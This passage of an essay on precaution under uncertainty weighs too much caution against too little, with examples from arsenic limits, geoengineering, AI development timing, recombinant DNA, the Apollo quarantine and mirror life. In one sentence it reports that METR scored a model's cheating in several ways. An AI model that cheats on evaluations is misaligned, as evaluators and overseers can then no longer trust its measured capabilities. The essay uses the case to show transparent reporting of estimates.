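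The last objection is serious, but it applies to careless weighting rather than to averages. For one person's chance of getting cancer, a 50% chance of a 2% risk is the same as a 1% risk. A regulator who sees the distribution as well as the mean can also tell whether the figure comes from one settled theory or from a dispute between two theories. Nichols and Zeckhauser admit that experts would have to supply subjective probabilities for the most uncertain steps. The biases that Carlsmith worried about could then affect the distributions, and Finkel adds that such analyses are expensive and easy to manipulate.

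### Value judgements inside the estimate

The proposal assumes scientists can estimate a risk first and leave all the value judgements to somebody else. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in the 1950s that they can't. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Heather Douglas, another philosopher, later extended the argument to choices scientists make well before they reach a conclusion, such as how to classify an unclear result.

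Finkel discusses an example that shows how much such a choice can matter. Two laboratories run the same animal experiment and get results that differ by a single tumour. The best-fitting curves put the risk from a small dose at about 1 in 1.7 million for one laboratory and 1 in 10,000 for the other. A pathologist's decision about one doubtful lump could therefore change the estimate by a factor of 174. The pathologist risks a false alarm by calling the lump a tumour and a missed danger by calling it harmless. By contrast, the EPA's cautious method gives estimates for the two laboratories that differ by only about 25%. This stability is a reason to use the method, apart from any wish to exaggerate the danger.

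Finkel adds that every single-figure summary involves a value judgement. If an analyst reports a 95th percentile, there is a 5% chance that the figure is too low and a 95% chance that it is too high, which makes sense if she thinks underestimating the risk is 19 times as bad as overestimating it. If she reports the median, she treats the two errors as equally bad. The mean seems easier to defend, because an official whose losses are proportional to the risk can use it to calculate each option's expected loss, and then apply her own values rather than the analyst's.

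The legal scholar Latin (1988), in *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment*, argued that social policy should play as large a part in choosing a risk estimate as in deciding which risks are acceptable. Estimates of the risk from saccharin, an artificial sweetener, differed by a factor of more than a million, and scientists could not tell which was right. Regulators can't put off the choice until better evidence arrives, as scientists can, because waiting is itself a decision to leave things as they are. Latin also complained that agencies used cautious assumptions on some questions and moderate ones on others without explaining why.

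These arguments show that an assessment can't be entirely free of value judgements, but not that an analyst should choose cautious assumptions at every step. A legislature that wants cautious estimates could ask for the 95th percentile of the overall risk, and so make the value judgement once and in public. If an analyst instead takes the 95th percentile of each factor, nobody has chosen how cautious the overall estimate is.

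Rudner would rightly say that a scientist who reports a 10% risk has still judged the evidence good enough to support 10%. But the scientist can also show how the figure would change if she had judged differently. METR did this when it published a time horizon for each way of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. A pathologist could likewise report the risk with and without the doubtful tumour. Carlsmith published all six of his probabilities along with the total, so readers who disagree with his forecast of AI progress can substitute their own number, as he invites them to do.

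## Weighing too much caution against too little

Even with an honest estimate of a risk, a regulator who wants to err on the side of safety may not be able to tell which choice is safer. Keeping a new drug off the market protects people from its side effects, but some patients may die without it. A false alarm can therefore kill people as well as waste money, and in a few choices about existential risk, either too much or too little caution could cause a catastrophe.

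### A principle that forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein based the best-known objection to precautionary principles on this problem. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) attacks a strong version, under which governments must regulate any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He does not object to weak versions, such as the statement in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage.

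One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might have been killing more than 100 people a year, but the new one might save as few as six. The new limit would also cost over $200 million a year, and that money matters for health because richer people tend to live longer. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million, and one of the most careful studies put it at $15 million. At those rates, the new limit would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year, or about 13 using the $15 million figure.

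Someone who looks at the worst case for the old limit, 100 deaths, has to tighten it, while someone who looks at the worst case for the new limit, 29 deaths, has to keep the old one. The EPA also worried that higher water bills would drive people to private wells, which have high levels of contamination. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein concludes that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all".

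Manson made much the same complaint about the catastrophe principle, but Sunstein uses ordinary cases rather than a far-fetched chain from emission cuts to nuclear war. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and the substitutes for asbestos carry their own risks. Sunstein thinks people overlook such risks because they attend to one danger at a time, usually a new or vivid one. During the sniper shootings around Washington in October 2002, for example, many residents took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put some of them in more danger.

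The link between regulatory spending and deaths is disputed, as Sunstein says. But even if all his figures are right, they paralyse only someone who follows the strong principle. An official who compares the two sides can see that, at one death per $15 million spent, the new limit is worthwhile if it saves more than 13 people a year. She then has to determine from the evidence on arsenic whether it would save that many.

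### Steel's reply

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel says he thinks a precautionary principle can survive this objection. He calls the objection a dilemma, since critics say that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. He rejects several of the usual replies. Setting a minimum standard of evidence doesn't help when the harm from the precaution also meets it. Saying that precaution is always relative to one danger doesn't help either. Surgeons prescribe antibiotics as a precaution against infection, but anyone who sets policy on antibiotics should also consider resistant bacteria.

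Steel's answer is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He turns this into two requirements:

- **Consistency.** The version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. (A "version" states how much evidence is enough, how bad the harm must be and what people should then do.)
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the first test, people should prefer the less costly.

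One version of the precautionary principle requires governments to restrict any activity that could plausibly lead to catastrophe. This includes emitting greenhouse gases, because climate change could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. Steel sees little reason to call that loss a catastrophe, although it is large, so the same version doesn't forbid the tax.

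Manson reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and found two practical problems. Steel doesn't say what makes an outcome catastrophic, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Steel also wants precaution in scientists' methods, in governments' instructions to regulators and in the rule regulators apply. Manson thinks this counts the same harm two or three times, much as the EPA did when it made cautious choices at almost every stage of an assessment.

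Steel escapes the paralysis only where just one option could be catastrophic. Suppose halting AI research could plausibly leave people defenceless against an engineered pandemic. The version of the precautionary principle that requires governments to halt the research then also forbids them to halt it. Governments can look for a milder precaution with no catastrophic side effect, such as longer testing. Or they can demand stronger evidence until only one of the dangers still qualifies, but then they are comparing the evidence on both sides, as Sunstein would want.

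### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering is one such choice. Aircraft could spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases. The gases would stay in the air, so if the spraying stopped for long, most of the warming it had offset would occur quickly. Climate scientists call this termination shock.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) points out that a war, a solar flare or a volcanic eruption could cause such a stoppage. Spraying could then turn a disaster that people would have survived into a much worse one, even though it might not look like a global catastrophic threat on its own. An analyst who studies each danger separately will miss this part of the risk.

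How much warming the particles hide makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a disaster that stops the spraying:

| Policy | Catastrophe from warming | Catastrophe from termination shock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spraying | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Hide a little warming | 2% | 10% × 10% = 1% | 3% |
| Hide nearly all of it | 1% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 6% |

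A reader who compared only the first and last rows of the table would reject geoengineering. Ignoring termination shock would instead favor using as much of it as possible. With other figures, no spraying at all might be best, but the table still shows why "Is geoengineering dangerous?" is a poor question to start from.

### Whether slower progress is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster progress often reduces existential risk more than slowing down dangerous technology does. Their argument depends on the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Goff (2025) explains. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war once nuclear weapons exist, lasts as long as people stay at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing a technology and disappears once that technology is established.

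If humanity faces a state risk, it is safer to pass through the dangerous period quickly. Suppose that the risk is 0.04% a year and that the period will last 50 years at the present speed of progress. The yearly risks add up to 2%, compared with 1% at twice the speed and 4% at half the speed. This assumes that the danger ends. If every later technology is just as dangerous, faster progress only changes which technology causes our extinction, so the argument depends on something like Thorstad's "time of perils".

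Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to give up more for safety. Risk might then rise as technology develops and fall once people can afford to reduce it, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

Transition risks complicate this. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total unchanged. A passage from the paper that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes adds an exception: faster growth increases transition risk if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the yearly danger, as it might if researchers had less time to learn from each one. Suppose that doubling the rate makes the yearly danger four times as high. The period lasts half as long, so the total transition risk doubles. If progress runs at x times its present speed, and the total transition risk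 at the present speed is b, the risks add up to

0.02/x + bx

This total is lowest when x = √(0.02/b). If b is 0.5%, the safest speed is twice the present one, which reduces the total from 2.5% to 2%. If b is 8%, the safest speed is half the present one, which reduces the total from 10% to 8%. The safest speed is never zero, because the first term grows without limit as progress slows. In a newer abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

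In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an earlier version doubted that wealth would make people safer, arguing that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest and may stay afraid however rich they become. That seems right about military technology, and it weakens the case for the Kuznets curve, but it doesn't affect the simpler point about spending less time in danger.

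A more serious difficulty for AI is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result concerns acceleration that is neutral between sectors, where protective technology speeds up along with dangerous technology. A company that trains more powerful models faster may not speed up research on controlling them. If it doesn't, the company adds to the transition risk and may not end the dangerous period any sooner. The model gives a good reason not to treat general stagnation as safe, but it doesn't show whether a government should slow down AI.

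### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He considers a society that can use advanced AI for as long as it likes and then stop. While it uses AI, incomes grow by 10% a year and there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. When it stops, the growth and the risk both end, and people keep their higher incomes.

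Jones starts from what people pay to avoid fatal risks, which suggests that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and loses 1% of everything. Society should therefore continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so that point eventually arrives. When it arrives depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

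| What doubling someone's income is worth | When to stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every income | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much after each doubling | After 4.5 years | 1.57 times as high | 4% |

In the first row, for example, the value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises by the natural logarithm of consumption. The value reaches 10 after 40 years of growth at 10%, when the logarithm is 4. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

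So if two people agree completely about AI but disagree about how much extra money is worth to the rich, one could accept a 33% chance of extinction and the other only 4%. Economists often regard the second row as at least as realistic as the first. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives as well as raising their incomes, since extra years don't lose value the way extra money does.

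Trammell and Aschenbrenner complain that studies of this trade-off usually treat stagnation as perfectly safe. Jones's model does too, since nothing threatens its society once it stops using AI. If other dangers remained and AI could reduce them, it might be right to keep using AI for longer. Jones also leaves out future generations, which biases the answer the other way. He measures the loss from extinction by the value living people place on their own lives, and anyone who also counts the people who would otherwise have been born should stop much sooner.

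### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing and disease, which superintelligence might cure. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

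He takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only people who already exist. His models allow for progress in safety research and for people who care less about distant years, and he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 400 if superintelligence went well. (Both figures are invented.) If they die at once when it goes badly, building it raises their average lifespan as long as the chance of disaster is below

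1 − 40/400 = 90%

Even so, it may be worth waiting. Roughly 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and they miss the benefits if superintelligence comes later. With the chance of disaster now at 20%, a year's delay helps the people alive today if it reduces that chance by more than about 0.8 × 0.75% = 0.6 percentage points. They should wait while safety research is reducing the risk faster than that, and go ahead when it no longer is. In Clark's summary of the paper, too, a pause makes sense only at the very end of development and is risky even then.

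Counting future generations changes the answer. A year's delay makes almost no difference to a future that might last millions of years, while extinction would end it. On that view, people should wait as long as doing so reduces the total risk, even by a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Bostrom says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that anyone who wants to know which timing is best overall would have to consider it.

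In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so a defender could say that a view that counts everyone alive is already broader than most, but this doesn't show that governments are right. The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient chooses the operation for herself, whereas a few companies would be making this choice for eight billion people, including healthy 20-year-olds who would rather wait until developers can build AI more safely.

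### Emergencies and exceptional powers

The people who enforce caution can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp argue that governments facing a frightening threat tend to give themselves emergency powers and keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and much of the later surveillance was based on it. The threat of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and the worst-run governments may also be the quickest to declare an emergency.

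Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of human extinction would be the best excuse of all for extreme measures such as mass surveillance. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* discusses a system in which everybody would have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor so that nobody could build a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the armed forces, technology firms and powerful states that would run such a system often create the danger themselves.

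A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too, so an analyst should include it in the same calculation. Suppose a surveillance system reduces the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by 3 points. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the system does more harm than good, because 3 × 0.5 is more than 1, but if tyranny is a fifth as bad, the system is worthwhile, because 3 × 0.2 is less than 1.

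Cremer and Kemp would rather ban dangerous technologies, and want citizens to have a say in which risks to take. They point out that a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed research on using the weather as a weapon. But people could expect far more money and power from AI than from weather weapons, so more of them would be tempted to cheat, and governments would need some way to catch them. Inspecting a few large data centres would still be far less intrusive than putting a camera on everyone. The warning applies more to particular measures than to caution in general.

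### How well people have forecast AI

Old forecasts offer some evidence on whether people are too cautious or not cautious enough. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the experts said 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their systems had reached that standard.

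One surprise proves little, since about one in twelve events with a probability of 8.6% should happen. But the Institute found the same error on other questions. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. These questions weren't independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in AI would produce a surprise on all four. Still, Todd compared more recent forecasts and found an error in the same direction.

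People have also expected too much of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. He said it might take ten, but radiologists were still in demand long after the five years had passed.

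The recent forecasts that underestimated the speed of AI progress were mostly about test scores, while Simon and Hinton were predicting what AI would do to whole occupations. Someone who evaluates dangerous capabilities could reasonably raise her forecasts of test scores, but she has less reason to assume that effects on the world will follow as quickly. Some harms could still come sooner than others, since an AI can break into a computer without institutions such as hospitals having to reorganise first.

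### Why regulators and developers lean different ways

If a drug regulator approves a drug that kills people, their families will know whom to blame, but if she rejects one that would have saved people, nobody can identify the victims. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that this difference in blame makes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) too cautious. About thirty years earlier, they had taught a course for FDA officials, and most of those who explained their reluctance to rely on uncertain estimates said they didn't want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. The FDA had never approved thalidomide for morning sickness, the use that caused birth defects in Europe, though it later approved the drug for cancer.

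Suppose a drug saves 15% of the patients who take it and kills 10%. A patient who simply wants to live should take it, since it raises her chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks killing a patient is 1.5 times as bad as failing to save one will be indifferent, because 10% × 1.5 = 15%. Anyone who gives killing more weight than that will reject the drug, even though it saves more people than it kills.

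Uncertainty makes the bias stronger. In a survey, 91 American state judges imagined that they ran a drug company and had to choose between two chemicals for medical scans. The old one killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, though it might be anywhere between zero and 1 in 50,000. Over 30 million scans, the old chemical would kill 300 people and the new one 200 on average, but 57% of the judges chose the old one. Most said they were worried about lawsuits.

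Voters can push regulators the same way. In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) asked Americans what they would pay to remove traces of prescription drugs from their drinking water, and households were willing to pay an average of $157 a year. At the usual American valuation of a life, that spending would make sense if the traces killed about 5,100 people a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. The doses are typically less than a thousandth of the smallest dose that has any medical effect. Respondents may have named higher amounts because they were offered no other use for the money, but their answers still suggest how they would react to a news story about the traces.

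Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that outsiders can't easily see how the FDA balances risks against benefits. The agency has also changed when the people it was failing could speak up. On 11 October 1988, AIDS activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 months in 2003.

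AI developers have the opposite incentives. Suppose a company will gain $100 billion if its model works and can lose at most the $400 billion it is worth. On those figures alone, it should release the model if the chance of disaster is below 100/(100 + 400) = 20%. If everyone together would gain $1 trillion from success and lose $99 trillion in a disaster, the limit for society is 1%. Between 1% and 20%, the company can expect to profit from a risk that other people shouldn't want it to take.

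*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds something similar even for developers who would die in the catastrophe themselves. It finds that a risk of a few percent could surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble more. Better safety techniques may therefore not always help. A developer willing to accept a 20% risk might use them to launch sooner at that same risk.

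Fear of lawsuits could make a company as cautious as those judges, but only about accidents that leave someone alive to sue and whose damages the company could pay. The law therefore does the least to keep developers from risking the worst accidents.

These incentives also affect what people learn from history. According to Manson's review, Steel lists many cases in which too little precaution did severe harm, and relatively few in which too much precaution blocked or delayed something useful. Excessive precaution may be rarer, but we would expect a list like Steel's even if the two errors were equally common, because a drug that nobody developed leaves no record of the patients it would have saved.

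### Recognising each error

An analysis is probably too cautious if:

- it sets the upper estimate of the danger against the best estimate of what the precaution would do, as someone would who compared arsenic's 100 deaths a year with the 13 from the cost of regulation;
- it treats waiting as safe, without asking what other dangers people would face meanwhile;
- it proposes sweeping powers and doesn't say who would hold them or how they would end;
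- no test result would lead its author to recommend less caution.

An analysis is probably not cautious enough if:

- it treats a danger that nobody has proved as though its probability were zero;
- it relies on forecasts from people who have recently been surprised by how fast AI improved, and makes no correction;
- it counts the benefits to everyone but only the developer's share of the losses;
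- it leaves out future generations without telling the reader, as Bostrom was careful not to do;
- it lists every way in which a regulation could backfire and no unexpected benefits. Steel accuses critics of environmental rules of doing this, and Manson replies that the fault lies with the critics, since anyone who weighs one risk against another is free to count both.

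## Changing the default when circumstances change

An analyst should be willing to relax a cautious default in response to evidence, since otherwise there is little point in running tests. A default can also become wrong without any new evidence about the danger, because the consequences of error can change. Caution is the better choice when the probability of danger exceeds K/(K + L), where K is the loss from a false alarm and L the loss from a missed danger. New findings change the probability, but other developments change the threshold. If the precaution becomes less burdensome, K falls and the threshold falls with it. If engineers find a way to reverse the harm, L falls and the threshold rises. L also falls if somebody else will cause the harm anyway, because the precaution then prevents less.

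### What waiting is worth

Suppose a company could release a new product today. It would gain 10 if the product is safe and lose 100 if it is dangerous, and nobody could undo the release. With a 5% chance of danger, releasing it now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

That beats never releasing it, so a company that considers only those two options will go ahead. But suppose the company could first run a decisive test that costs 1. It would then release the product only if it was safe, and the plan would be worth

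0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

Testing first is better if the test itself causes a loss of less than 5, the average loss it prevents.

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, worked out the idea for irreversible decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. A planner can't restore the wilderness once she has built on it, but she can still build later if she waits. If she expects to learn more, she therefore has a reason to wait, which she will miss if she only compares today's average costs and benefits.

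The OECD gives three conditions for this sort of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If earlier research had already cut the chance of danger to 1%, releasing the product at once would be worth 8.9, and the test would be worth buying only if it cost less than 1. If the company could withdraw a dangerous product after losing 10 instead of 100, an immediate release would be worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, which is more than the 8.5 from testing first. If the company waited without running any test, it would learn nothing from the delay.

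Real tests are rarely decisive. If this one missed a fifth of dangerous products, the average loss would still be 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1, so the company should pay at most 4 for it.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built on the land. Often people can learn only by trying. Suppose a small trial would reveal whether the product is dangerous, and would lose 2 if it is. The trial is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4 to the company, more than either the test or an immediate release. Drugs can be tried this way because a drug harms only the people who take it, but a microbe that can escape and multiply can't be tried on a small scale.

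Caution can be hard to reverse too. A government that closes a research programme for ten years may find that the people who knew how to run it have retired. In that case option value counts partly against the precaution.

### When other people can act too

So far the company has made the decision alone. Suppose instead that several laboratories could each release a dangerous organism. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the organism safe. If n laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

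1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each laboratory independently has a 5% chance of going ahead with a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 40% for ten laboratories and 92% for fifty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person in the group decides for everybody. For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

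Bostrom and his co-authors argue that people should be less willing to act alone when others could take the same action. They could pool their evidence or, if they can't communicate, each require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act if she estimates that the benefit is above zero. If two people could each act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error, and if four could, only if it is above 1 times the typical error.

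The unilateralist's curse is weaker when everyone makes the same mistake. If ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If they all rely on one flawed study, they will mostly be wrong together, and the chance is closer to 5% than to 40%. The same calculation applies when any member of a group can block something. If ten governments must all ratify a good treaty and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails about 40% of the time, so the cautious choice for a doubtful government may be to sign.

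*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the remedy, and quotes a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who defied the majority have done a lot of good. But humanity has survived all their mistakes so far, so history is a poor guide to mistakes that nobody would survive.

A rival can also make restraint more dangerous. Suppose the regulator can let a technology proceed, restrict it or halt it, and a rival country will build it if she halts it but will buy the restricted version if she allows one. If she halts it and the technology is dangerous, the rival's accident will do 650 units of harm to her country, on top of the 250 units her country loses by going without the technology.

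| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous, no rival | Loss if dangerous, with rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrict | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Halt | 250 | 250 | 900 |

Under maximin, she would halt if there were no rival. With the rival, the worst loss is 900 from halting and 300 from restricting, so she would restrict instead. Restricting now loses less than halting whether the technology is safe or dangerous, so no sensible rule would lead her to halt.

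She may be unsure what the rival will do. If the technology is certainly dangerous and the rival goes ahead with probability q, halting loses 250 + 650q on average. That is less than 300 only if q is below 50/650, or 7.7%. An inspection treaty that brought q below 7.7% would give her a reason to halt again, even though the technology would be the same.

Anyone in a race can justify going ahead by saying that somebody else will do it anyway, but that assumption can be wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which Bostrom et al. say set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat, which had been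 his reason for going ahead.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is a technique for moving genes from one species to another, usually into bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object because he feared that the virus's genes might end up in a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut.

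In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one gave bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have, and the other linked the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading, according to the condition Talbot quotes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

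The second condition was easier to meet. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and discussed biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They voted that work should proceed with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. The first condition was harder to meet because, as Fredrickson says, the answers would have to come from the experiments that scientists considered too hazardous.

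In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for recombinant DNA research. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the official notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The rules banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four grades of laboratory, from P1, which was much like an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

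People were reassured partly by thinking harder about what they already knew. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that laboratories had kept since the 1920s. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb this. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

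NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by putting the genes of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 inside a P4 laboratory and giving mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. None of the mice became infected. This result was informative because mice are sensitive to the virus's DNA. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports that injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less of the DNA was typically enough to infect a mouse, although the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the whole virus. Animals that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, stayed uninfected.

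The experiments were good evidence about live K-12 carrying a virus, which was much of what people had feared, but they didn't settle everything. Some of the recombinant DNA infected mice when the researchers extracted it from its carrier and injected it, and one mouse virus can't represent every gene someone might insert.

NIH first relaxed the rules substantially in December 1978, shortly before the polyoma results appeared in print. It lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It also set up a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, NIH would publish it at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, and an official would decide after the committee had voted. At least six of the committee's 25 voting members had to know about matters such as law, ethics or public health. NIH then amended the rules about every three months.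 The Congressional Research Service (1982) lists two further rounds of relaxation in 1980, and in 1981 the committee voted to exempt K-12 research altogether. By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without anyone demonstrating a hazard.

The 1974 pause was still defensible because waiting had option value. Escaped bacteria might have been impossible to recall, scientists expected to learn more, and the pause on the most worrying experiments lasted less than a year. The stricter rules of 1976 are harder to defend, since some of the evidence against them was already available. NIH had unusual control over who did the research because most American biologists in the field relied on federal grants. Congress considered 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none, so private companies followed the rules only by choice.

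### Quarantine for the Moon

In July 1969 the crew of Apollo 11 might have brought home microbes that nothing on Earth was immune to. Few scientists expected this, but NASA assumed that lunar material was dangerous until tests showed otherwise. It isolated the astronauts for three weeks after they left the Moon, while technicians exposed mice, quail, fish, insects and plants to lunar dust.

NASA's quarantine gave much less protection than it appeared to. After the capsule landed in the Pacific, a diver opened the hatch to pass isolation suits to the crew, which let cabin air escape. The three-week limit would also have missed a disease that develops slowly, such as leprosy. If there had been a dangerous organism on board, the quarantine might well have failed.

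NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 12 and Apollo 14 and dropped it before Apollo 15 in 1971. Three harmless landings would have been weak evidence by themselves, because even if each had carried a one-in-three risk, all three would have been harmless about 30% of the time. The rocks were much stronger evidence. They showed no sign of life, and they contained almost no water and very little carbon, which explained why the Moon would be sterile even where nobody had landed. That explanation doesn't apply to Mars, which once had rivers and lakes, and international guidelines still call for strict containment of Martian samples.

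### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which are mirror images. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not detect it.

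Nobody has made a mirror organism yet. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says that scientists might be able to develop one in the next ten to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. According to KZ24 News (2026), in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), they said nobody should create mirror bacteria until there is convincing evidence that they are safe, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term goal until they studied the danger. Their warning is more credible because it went against their own earlier ambitions.

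Mirror bacteria might be less dangerous than feared, because they could digest fewer of the nutrients around them. British scientific advisers also say, according to KZ24 News, that the reversed structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The same outlet reports that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic spread, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem.

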